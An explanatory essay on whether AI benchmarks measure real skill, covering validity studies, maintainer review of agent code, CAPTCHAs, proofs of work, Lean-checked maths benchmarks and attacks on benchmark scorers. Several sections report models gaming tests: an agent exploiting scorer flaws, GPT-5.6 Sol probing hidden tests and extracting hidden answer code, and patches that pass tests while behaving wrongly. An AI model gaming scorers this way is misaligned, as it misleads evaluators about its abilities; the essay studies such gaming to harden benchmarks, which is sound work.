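The largest recent study of how benchmarks relate to each other is by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. They dropped four because the top models barely beat the median, and four because scores depended heavily on the answer format.

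The method comes from psychology. Tests of the same concept should rank people in a similar order (convergent validity), and tests of different concepts should agree less (discriminant validity). Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, then compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models.

Benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge failed the discriminant test because their model rankings agreed about as well across the two groups as within them. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly, using either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. They measured accuracy as the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. For pairs with one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, separate scores raised that chance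 by only 0.011 on average, less than the 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks.

The method can detect a difference when there is one. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that do well on one kind tend to do badly on the other. Using separate scores improved predictions for these pairs of benchmarks by 0.062.

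An evaluator might find the agreement between capability benchmarks encouraging, because it suggests that a puzzle score could stand in for a broader skill. But newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, which makes unrelated skills look related. Consider six invented models from three generations:

| | Puzzle score | Engineering score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, model A | 20 | 30 |
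| 2024, model B | 30 | 20 |
| 2025, model C | 50 | 60 |
| 2025, model D | 60 | 50 |
| 2026, model E | 80 | 90 |
| 2026, model F | 90 | 80 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.92, but this reflects only that both rose over time. Within each year, the model with the higher puzzle score has the lower engineering score, so a buyer who used puzzle scores to choose between two current models would get the one that is worse at engineering.

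Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't remove this general ability, and suggest subtracting the main factor that all the benchmarks share. They repeated the analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after, and the findings held in both groups. This helps, but the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so each group can still contain weak and strong models.

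Two benchmarks can also rank models similarly because they are scored the same way. In a comparison of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the researchers distinguished only between scoring by a language model and all other scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero. Agreement between a cryptographic puzzle and another exactly scored benchmark might therefore partly reflect the shared scoring method.

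A benchmark's label can be misleading too. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

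The study can't show whether any of these scores predict performance on practical work. It used only tasks that involve a single exchange and don't require human scoring, which excludes most of an engineer's work.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their scoring. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

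Bean and colleagues also explain how a convenient test can give misleading results. AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles the same kind of problem with larger numbers. The exam's exact answer key doesn't make up for the lack of such problems.

### What exact tests miss

The evidence is better in software engineering because people can review code that an automatic scorer has passed. *METR's Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed all the hidden tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

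METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions, four of which had passed the tests. None was ready to merge into the project. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one still got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original task took.

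In several runs, the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. METR excluded these runs and confirmed that the agent had not written code just to satisfy particular tests. The remaining gap therefore came from what the tests left out, not from cheating. With only four passing submissions, the study provides little evidence about the size of the gap. The reviewers were also not the projects' own maintainers.

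METR's larger 2026 review, in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches, addressed both weaknesses. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of these. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a 34% approval rate would become a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the automatic tests.

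The gap ranged from 18 to 43 points across projects. METR had only one maintainer for the project with the largest gap, so that gap may partly reflect one person's standards. METR also checked whether the tests had rejected good code. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes to do it, at which the model succeeds half the time.

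| Model | Time horizon by automatic tests | Time horizon by maintainer review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The two methods also rank the models differently. GPT-5 comes second by automatic tests but ties for last under maintainer review, and METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. An evaluator therefore can't correct for what the tests miss by subtracting the same amount from every score. These estimates are rough, because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate. METR considers only the large overall difference between the two methods robust. It is less sure that maintainer approval improved more slowly than test scores,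 and models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have different results.

These studies measure how much an exact test can miss, which matters because a hardness proof needs an exact test. But they don't show that closing shortcuts makes a test less realistic. SWE-bench's tests would miss poor documentation whether or not an agent could look up the answer.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to compare scores on provably hard tasks with an outside measure of real work. *CryptanalysisBench* is designed to measure skill at breaking ciphers, so its scores don't show whether success on a cryptographic puzzle predicts some other skill.

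A suitable experiment might give planted problems to a group of models and compare their scores with maintainers' reviews of the same models' code. It would also need similar puzzles without a hardness proof. Without them, if scores on the planted problems predicted engineering skill poorly, the cause might be puzzles in general rather than the features that make these ones secure.

The models should also be similar in general ability, which makes it hard to find enough of them. If a researcher tested 20 such models and found a correlation of 0.3 between puzzle scores and maintainers' approval, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.66. The result would be consistent with anything from a slightly negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one.

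## Can cheating be made as hard as the skill itself?

Without that experiment, an evaluator could still try to prove that a test measures something useful by using a reduction, the kind of proof cryptographers use to argue that nobody will break a scheme. The evaluator would instead show that any system that passes the test could also solve a problem people care about, and conclude that every pass is worth something.

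The evaluator then wouldn't need to separate experts from cheats, because any trick for passing the test would also solve the problem. The reduction itself doesn't need an unproven assumption either. If the problem turns out to be easy, every system that passes can still solve it, though passing will be less impressive.

### CAPTCHAs

The earliest clear example is the CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, often by asking visitors to type a distorted word. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) gives the formal definition. It defines an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution for drawing them, and a function that gives the right answer to each. The problem is hard if no current program solves random instances with a stated accuracy in a stated time, and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to find. A test is a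 CAPTCHA if most people can pass it and any program that passes often enough could be used to build a program that solves a hard AI problem.

Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win situation because either programs fail and websites can keep them out, or a program passes and somebody has solved a useful problem in AI. They contrasted this with factoring, where a faster method would be useful mainly for breaking codes.

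They also required the test's code to be public, with only its random choices kept secret. Suppose a test mixes paragraphs from a secret book with computer-generated ones, and the test-taker has to pick out those that make sense. This isn't a CAPTCHA, because a program with a copy of the book could pass without any advance in AI. A benchmark whose security depends on keeping a fixed set of questions private would fail by the same standard.

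A reduction can guarantee much less than it seems to. In one of their tests, MATCHA, the solver sees an image and a distorted picture, and has to say whether the picture was made from that image. To turn a program that passes into one that identifies distorted pictures, compare the picture with every image in the collection and choose at random among those that the program calls a match. If the collection has *m* images and the program passes with probability *η*, this picks the right image with probability at least

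*η* / (1 + 2*m*(1 − *η*)).

With 1,000 images and a pass rate of 99%, the guarantee is only 4.7%, because even rare false matches add up over a thousand comparisons. With a pass rate of 90%, it falls to about 0.4%, not far above the 0.1% that a random guess would achieve if all the images were equally likely. The program might do much better, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The practical tests avoid this loss by making the test identical to the problem. Yahoo's CAPTCHA required the solver to read a distorted word, so any program that passed could read words distorted in that way. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik soon wrote a program that passed about 80% of the time. They claimed significant progress in general text recognition, but von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged there was no proof that such a program could read text under other distortions. The group had used a set of visual puzzles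 from the 1970s for another test. Programs had also overtaken people on those puzzles, without matching people's wider ability to reason about what they see.

The reduction held in both cases, but only for the problem as stated, with its particular distribution of instances. An evaluator who wanted a reduction to "reading" or "software engineering" would first have to define the skill just as precisely. The definition also covers only programs working alone, so a bot that forwards the picture to a paid worker passes without anyone having solved an AI problem.

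### Proofs of useful work

Some problems allow a stronger reduction, in which a program that does well on random instances can be turned into one that solves every instance. Researchers developed this idea while looking for a less wasteful replacement for the calculations behind Bitcoin, in which computers compete to find inputs whose hashes start with enough zeros. In 1992, Dwork and Naor had already hoped for a version of their email scheme in which the sender's computation also served another purpose. Such a scheme is called a proof of useful work. It would give an evaluator a certificate that a system had done a piece of real work and not something that takes less computation.

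*Proofs of Useful Work* (Ball, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) starts from well-studied problems such as finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, or 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious method for 3SUM takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and researchers conjecture that no method is much faster on every list. But this conjecture implies only that some lists are hard, and a test needs random instances to be hard.

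Ball and colleagues therefore converted such problems into evaluating polynomials of low degree, which are as hard to evaluate at random points as at the worst ones. To see why, suppose a program can evaluate a quadratic polynomial *p* only at random points, and we want *p*(*x*) for a particular *x*. We pick a random *r* and compute

3*p*(*x* + *r*) − 3*p*(*x* + 2*r*) + *p*(*x* + 3*r*),

which always equals *p*(*x*). If *p*(*x*) = *x*², *x* = 5 and *r* = 2, this is 3 × 49 − 3 × 81 + 121 = 25. In the real construction, the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, so each of the three points is completely random on its own. A fast program for random points therefore gives a fast program for every point, and for every instance of the original problem. This closes the gap that remained with CAPTCHAs, but only for problems that have this algebraic form.

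The claim of usefulness did not hold up. Ball and colleagues later added a note to the paper's record saying that a "generic naive construction" already satisfied their definition, as anonymous reviewers had pointed out. The revised paper, *Proofs of Work from Worst-Case Assumptions* (Ball, Rosen and colleagues, 2018), kept the hardness results but dropped "useful" from the title. According to *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski and Weinstein, 2026), an honest solver also had to solve many instances to prove that it had solved one.

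Komargodski and Weinstein describe a naive scheme for any task, in which the solver does the task and then separately searches for a lucky hash. Suppose the task takes *t* steps and each hash wins with probability 1/*t*. A solver who does the task and then tries *t* hashes wins about 63% of the time, but a cheat who skips the task has the same chance of winning with half the work. If the solver has to try 9*t* hashes, the cheat avoids only 10% of the work, but the honest solver does ten times as much work as the task requires. An evaluator who attached a secure puzzle to a realistic task would have the same problem, because the proof would cover only the puzzle.

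People also disagree about what counts as useful. Dotan and Tochner (2020) argue in *Proofs of Useless Work* that people must be able to submit problems they value, since a system that dictates the problems may produce answers nobody wants. But solvers who choose their own problems can cheat by choosing easy ones.

Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025) addressed this conflict in an earlier, fuller version of the matrix paper. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps by the standard method. AI models spend most of their computing time on such products, with matrices as large as 40,000 × 40,000. To multiply matrices *A* and *B*, the solver does the following:

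1. Use a fresh random seed, together with *A* and *B*, to generate two matrices of random noise, *E* and *F*.
2. Multiply *A* + *E* by *B* + *F* in small blocks of size *r* × *r*, keeping every intermediate result.
3. Hash the intermediate results. The solver wins if the hash is below a threshold.
4. Subtract *AF* + *E*(*B* + *F*), which leaves the product *AB*.

If the noise were completely random, the last step would take two more full multiplications. A cheat who didn't want the answer could skip them and do only a third of the work. Komargodski and colleagues therefore build each noise matrix by multiplying an *n* × *r* matrix by an *r* × *n* one, so that adding and removing the noise takes little computation. With *n* = 40,000 and *r* = 100, the seven small multiplications this requires add less than 2% to the total work.

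A solver could also cheat by choosing all-zero matrices for *A* and *B*, since the final product would then be just *EF*, which is quick to compute. To prevent this, the solver hashes the intermediate results instead of the final answer. Each block of the noise is random when taken alone, so every intermediate result seems to require its own block multiplication, even if *A* and *B* are all zeros.

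Because the blocks are not independent, though, a cheat might be able to exploit the connections between them. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that this would take as much work as the multiplication itself. Their scheme therefore depends on a new assumption, whereas Ball and colleagues relied on older, better-studied ones. But it meets a much stricter standard of usefulness, in which someone would pay for the result, the solver picks the inputs, and the proof adds almost nothing to the computation.

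This is an achievement for blockchains but doesn't help much with evaluating AI. The scheme can certify that a solver followed a procedure because everyone knows the procedure in advance, so a pass demonstrates computing power, not skill. Komargodski and colleagues leave open which other tasks could work the same way, and note that some candidates don't divide naturally into smaller pieces as matrix multiplication does. Debugging a program has no fixed sequence of steps to hash. A solver can also win just as easily by multiplying matrices of zeros, so a pass doesn't prove that anyone wanted the answer.

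### Formal proofs

In mathematics, an evaluator can accept a proof whether the solver found it by insight or by blind search, because the proof itself can be checked. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel then checks every step. As long as Lean's axioms are consistent and the checker works, no amount of computing power will let a cheat prove a false statement. The test therefore needs no assumption about which problems are hard to compute. Proving theorems is also real work, so the test doesn't need a reduction to a useful problem.

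In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark of this kind from 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Paul Erdős posed or popularized the problems, and Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, selected the ones he judged most interesting and difficult. To pass, a model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. Five models had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the others settled none. Astra settled three more in further attempts that had larger budgets and cost over $220,000 in total.

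One of the three is a question Erdős first asked in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, the largest number can be less than that fraction of 2ⁿ if *n* is large enough. People can accept the proof as a mathematical result without knowing how the model reached it.

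The design prevents most of the usual ways to cheat. Guessing doesn't work because a submission must contain a proof. There was no published proof to copy when the benchmark was created, though future models may train on new ones. To prevent tampering, the agent works in one container and a program called Comparator checks its submission in another. Comparator rejects a submission that changes the theorem, redefines any of its terms or adds an axiom. If the submission passes these checks, Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again. The evaluator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox it runs in. But every problem uses the same software, so an error would matter for all of them and many people have a reason to look for one.

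Failures are harder to interpret than passes. A model might find a correct argument but run out of money translating it into Lean, especially if the argument depends on standard results missing from Lean's library, Mathlib. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore warn that the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

### Proving the wrong theorem

Lean can confirm that a proof matches its formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean without human help. The problem had nominally been open for about 30 years.

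In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum thread started by Nguyễn (2025), Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct. But he explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version was in the original 1996 paper, and the proof did not appear to apply to it. The easier version came from two obscure collections of problems, and Bloom thought Erdős might have written it down wrong. He compared the easier version's difficulty to that of a competition problem.

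Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem followed from a known result, though nobody had noticed this before Aristotle's proof. Boris Alexeev, who ran the system, believed the Lean statement was faithful to the problem on Bloom's website, and even slightly stronger. The translation into Lean may therefore have been fine, and the hypothesis already missing from the English version.

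Such differences could account for a large share of a model's passes even if few statements have them. Suppose 5 of a benchmark's 100 statements are accidentally easy. A model that solves 60% of the easy statements and 2% of the rest will pass on about 3 easy statements and 2 genuine ones. Most of its score then comes from mistakes in the benchmark, though 95% of the statements are correct. That share grows as the genuine problems get harder. If models are allowed to disprove statements, they can also pass when a careless statement is false for a trivial reason.

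Results on Erdős problems give some evidence of how often this happens. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of these problems, and it settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the nine statements came from seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved only four. The answer to one of the other three depended on what "density" meant. The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

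Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested their system on conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. A person reviewed all 44 that the system settled and found no misstatements, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 7%. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark that reuses the full set of conjectures, says that at least some are probably misstated.

Reviewing each solved statement by hand is a sensible precaution and takes little time when a model solves only a few. Bloom went further for *FrontierMath Erdős* by choosing the version of each problem that best captured its spirit and checking the new translations before any model saw them. But his approval is an expert's judgement, which Lean can't check.

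The risk is greater when an AI system writes the statement as well as the proof. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes an agent that checked some of the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 after translating them into Lean. If an agent like this misunderstands a theorem, it can correctly prove its own version instead. Comparator can enforce a trusted statement only if someone supplies one.

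### Verified software

The same methods apply to software. A verified program comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, a formal statement of what it should do. Lean's developers already run a benchmark called LeanEval that includes software-verification tasks. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, it uses Comparator to decide whether a submission passes. SWE-bench's hidden tests try only a limited number of inputs. Requiring a proof could avoid this weakness, because a proof covers every input the specification allows.

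However, specifications are easy to get wrong. Suppose an evaluator asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and proving that it does is trivial. If the evaluator adds that the output must be as long as the input, a program can return a list of zeros. If the evaluator also requires every number in the output to appear in the input, a program can turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 1].

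The specification has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. This rules out every wrong answer, but it still allows a program that tries all possible orders until it finds the right one. For 20 different numbers, that could take up to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ attempts. The evaluator would also need to limit running time, and perhaps memory.

Sorting is one of the simplest tasks in programming, and its specification fits in a sentence. A specification for a web browser would be enormous, with many more opportunities for mistakes. Even experts leave gaps, as the designers of the encryption scheme LIMA did.

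If the evaluator writes the specification, the test doesn't measure whether the AI system can work out what users need, which is much of an engineer's job. If the AI system writes it, the system can choose one that is easy to meet. Some of what METR's reviewers looked for, such as useful documentation, is also difficult to specify formally.

### What a domain needs

Cheating can be made as hard as the skill itself only if the domain has an exact test of success that people accept as the goal, and the evaluator can choose problems for their importance rather than because they are easy to check.

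Formal mathematics comes closest to the first condition, since mathematicians generally want to know whether a theorem is true, though they also want to understand why. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that experts have only begun to understand the ideas in Astra's proofs, and that finding the right question is often harder than answering it. In software, meeting the specification is the main goal for some components, such as a sorting routine, but rarely for a whole product.

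The second condition is harder to satisfy. Two earlier benchmarks of open problems, HorizonMath and *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, use only problems whose answer is an object that a computer can check, such as a graph with certain properties. This excludes most open problems, which require a proof of a general statement. Even these checks can be unreliable. In July 2026, *FrontierMath: Open Problems* removed two problems because the checking programs couldn't identify correct solutions reliably enough.

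Requiring a Lean proof allows many more problems, but only those that someone can state using definitions in Mathlib or short additions to it. In the thread about problem 124, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard cited the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The conjecture is that two quantities associated with an elliptic curve are equal. In November 2025, Mathlib had a definition of elliptic curves but not of either quantity. More problems should qualify as people add definitions. For now, the requirement favors fields such as combinatorics, whose objects are simpler to define, so a high score is weaker evidence of skill in the rest of mathematics.

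The First Proof project avoids this bias by accepting proofs in ordinary language. In its second round, 30 experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed. The experts could also assess originality and clarity, which Lean can't, but their verdicts were partly subjective, and experts will have to review the proofs from each new system.

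## How far can realistic tasks be secured without a proof?

Few jobs have a goal that Lean can check, and evaluators can't have a panel of experts judge every attempt. For tasks such as debugging software or setting up a server, evaluators write ordinary scoring programs and try to close the loopholes. This keeps the work realistic, but it can show only that the attacks someone has tried no longer succeed.

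### How exposed are current benchmarks?

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported on an agent that tried to score well on eight popular agent benchmarks without doing any of the work. According to Buntz (2026), *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, the agent scored 100% or very close to it on six benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the eighth.

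The group then automated the search with a tool called BenchJack. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark runs and where its scorer handles material a test-taker can influence. The agent looks for eight common kinds of flaw, then writes an exploit and improves it to pass as many tasks as possible. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

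BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The most damaging occurred when the agent and the scorer shared an environment, or when the scorer relied on output the agent could alter. For example, SWE-bench restores its own test files before grading but doesn't remove other files that a submission adds, and these can change the reported results.

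BenchJack could read the scorer's code. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models only the task descriptions and told them to look for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work. According to an AI judge, the models cheated on 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked the first 49 tasks the judge had flagged and found no false positives.

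A later paper by an overlapping group, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), gives a higher figure of 409 out of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. Both papers count 3,632 successful cheating runs, so the second figure is probably a recount of the same audit. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used set of 89 tasks, the number of exploitable tasks rose from 13 to 47. Either paper's count could be too low, because a task may have shortcuts that these three models missed.

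The models in these audits had instructions to cheat, but models also cheat without them. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these runs:

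| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting the runs as failures underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting them as successes assumes it could have solved them all. Leaving them out removes all the data for several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

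METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### Attackers and fixers

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by repairing the scorer before anyone takes the test. Wang and colleagues had a second agent patch each benchmark against BenchJack's exploits. The patches stopped almost all of them, but BenchJack then found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which were better designed from the start, with features such as strong separation between agent and scorer. Three rounds of patching cut the share of exploitable tasks to under 10% on these four, and to zero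 on two of them.

Zhong and colleagues developed a similar procedure that also checks whether honest solutions still pass. A typical round goes as follows:

1. An attacker model tries to pass the task without solving it. It can read the scorer's code and has three attempts.
2. If an attempt works, a fixer model edits a copy of the scorer to block it.
3. A solver model attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the edits stay. If it fails, the system undoes them and shows the fixer what went wrong.
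4. The attacker tries again on the repaired scorer. The process ends when all three attempts fail or the budget runs out.

When many tasks share code, fixing it for one task also fixes it for the others. Zhong and colleagues let the attacker read the scorer's code, which a model taking the test normally can't do, so that a weak attacker could find flaws that a stronger model might discover without that help. They ran the procedure with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the repaired scorers against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

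On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, the stronger model's attacks succeeded 39% of the time before the repairs and 17% after. When the model followed hints from published exploits, its success rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The repairs also blocked some honest work, lowering the share of honest attempts that passed from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a task about debugging a logistic regression, a new test blocked faked results but also rejected solutions that legitimately changed what the program was optimizing.

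On KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, the repairs cut the success rate from 76% to zero for unaided attacks and from 62% to zero for attacks based on published exploits. But the final scorer also rejected every honest solution. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had checked repairs with one reference solution instead of a solver model. That solution never used the standard way of loading custom code, so nobody noticed when a repair blocked it. An extra patch outside the loop raised the honest pass rate to 98%, and all the attacks still failed.

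Even the zero result doesn't rule out occasional success. It includes 49 unaided attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 49 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

Zeng and colleagues improved the procedure by moving the scorer to a separate environment, copying across only the files it needed to grade, and requiring every repair to pass three checks. A reviewer model rejects repairs that weaken the tests or change the task, stored honest solutions must still pass, and a solver that hasn't seen the scorer or a reference solution must be able to complete the task. In one case, all 11 stored solutions passed, but the solver's solution needed a file that the scorer no longer received. The fixer then restored the file while keeping the defenses in place.

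GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, made the repairs for 102 Terminal Bench tasks. These are the results when the stronger Claude Opus 5 attempted them:

| State of the scorer | Honest attempts that pass | Unaided attacks that succeed | Attacks with hints from published exploits | Attacks with access to the scorer's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
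| Fully repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Repaired without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

The full procedure prevented most unaided attacks with little effect on honest solvers. Without the checks, the scorer was slightly harder to exploit but rejected far more honest work. Repeated rounds of attack and repair also helped. When Zeng and colleagues instead collected up to 15 attacks in advance and made a single repair under the same checks, attacks with access to the code still succeeded 83.3% of the time.

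The fully repaired scorers depend heavily on their code staying secret, since an attacker who can read it still succeeds in 63.1% of attempts. They would fail von Ahn and colleagues' standard for CAPTCHAs, which required the code to be public.

The procedure also works best on tasks that current models can already solve. Zeng and colleagues used only tasks that the weaker model had solved after the move to a separate environment, because otherwise its failure on a repaired task would not be evidence about the repair. Evaluators most need secure tasks at the limit of what the best models can do, but Luna could not check repairs to those.

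A better scorer can't fix every task. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the scorer can't detect whether the agent overwrote the file.

Stronger attackers also find more gaps in a task's tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for patches to 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that passed the tests but behaved differently from the original fix on at least one input. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for an average of 57.8%. Some of these differences may be harmless, but on 21.8% of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patches differed on a case described in the issue, which is better evidence of a mistake. A hardness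 proof would apply to both models, while testing a task against the older model gives only limited reassurance about the newer one.

### Scorers that reject correct work

Fixers often close a loophole by adding a test, and the new test may reject correct solutions. Human test-writers make this mistake too. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

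In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required specific implementation details that the description didn't give, such as the function name `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't request. One such problem came from a change to a mathematics library that fixed three faults. The description mentions only one, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed just that one and failed. Another 5.1% of the problems had other flaws.

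These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. But they imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, have serious flaws. This is a high rate given that three experts had reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove such flaws.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder, the company later withdrew the recommendation after finding flaws in roughly 30% of the tasks. Rajan reports that the benchmark's maintainers then spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes per task. Even so, attackers with a single attempt could exploit 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

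AI systems can write tests faster than people, but their tests need checking. Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits, and 61.9% of these tests rejected the original, correct fix. In another stage, an AI judge assessed whether the new tests worked. Running the code could check 61 of its verdicts that a test blocked an exploit, and 30 of those were wrong. The judge classified seven tasks as repaired, but only one was.

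Rajan recommends running each new test on both the original fix and the exploit, and keeping the test only if the fix passes and the exploit fails. With this rule, the procedure produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one set of training data.

Checking that a test accepts a known correct solution is a useful minimum, but it can't show that the test accepts every correct solution. The SWE-bench tests that OpenAI criticized accept the original fix, but some of them reject other correct fixes. Zeng and colleagues collect many different solutions, which covers more cases, but a test could still reject a new correct solution.

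### Measuring how often models cheat

If an evaluator can't close every loophole, it helps to know how much each model relies on them. Suppose model A solves 50% of a benchmark's tasks and never cheats, so it scores 50%. Model B solves 40% and cheats successfully on 30% of the rest, so it scores 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 58% and ranks above A even though it solves fewer tasks.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures cheating with tasks altered so that, according to the paper, a model can pass them only by cheating. For example, an evaluator could ask for a function that turns 2 into 4 but include a test that passes only if the result is 5. A model that follows the instructions will fail, so a pass means that it did something else.

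Testing a model on an impossible version of a task detects every successful way of cheating on that version, including ways nobody has thought of, as long as it really is impossible. Few methods outside cryptography offer such a guarantee. But the guarantee applies only to the impossible version, and evaluators usually want to know about the real task.

In the example above, model A would pass none of the impossible versions and model B might pass 30%. If *s* is the share of real tasks that B can solve, then

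0.58 = *s* + 0.3(1 − *s*),

which gives *s* = 0.4 and puts A back in front. However, this calculation assumes that B cheats as often on real tasks it can't solve as on impossible ones. If impossible tasks tempt a model to cheat more, the correction will be too large.

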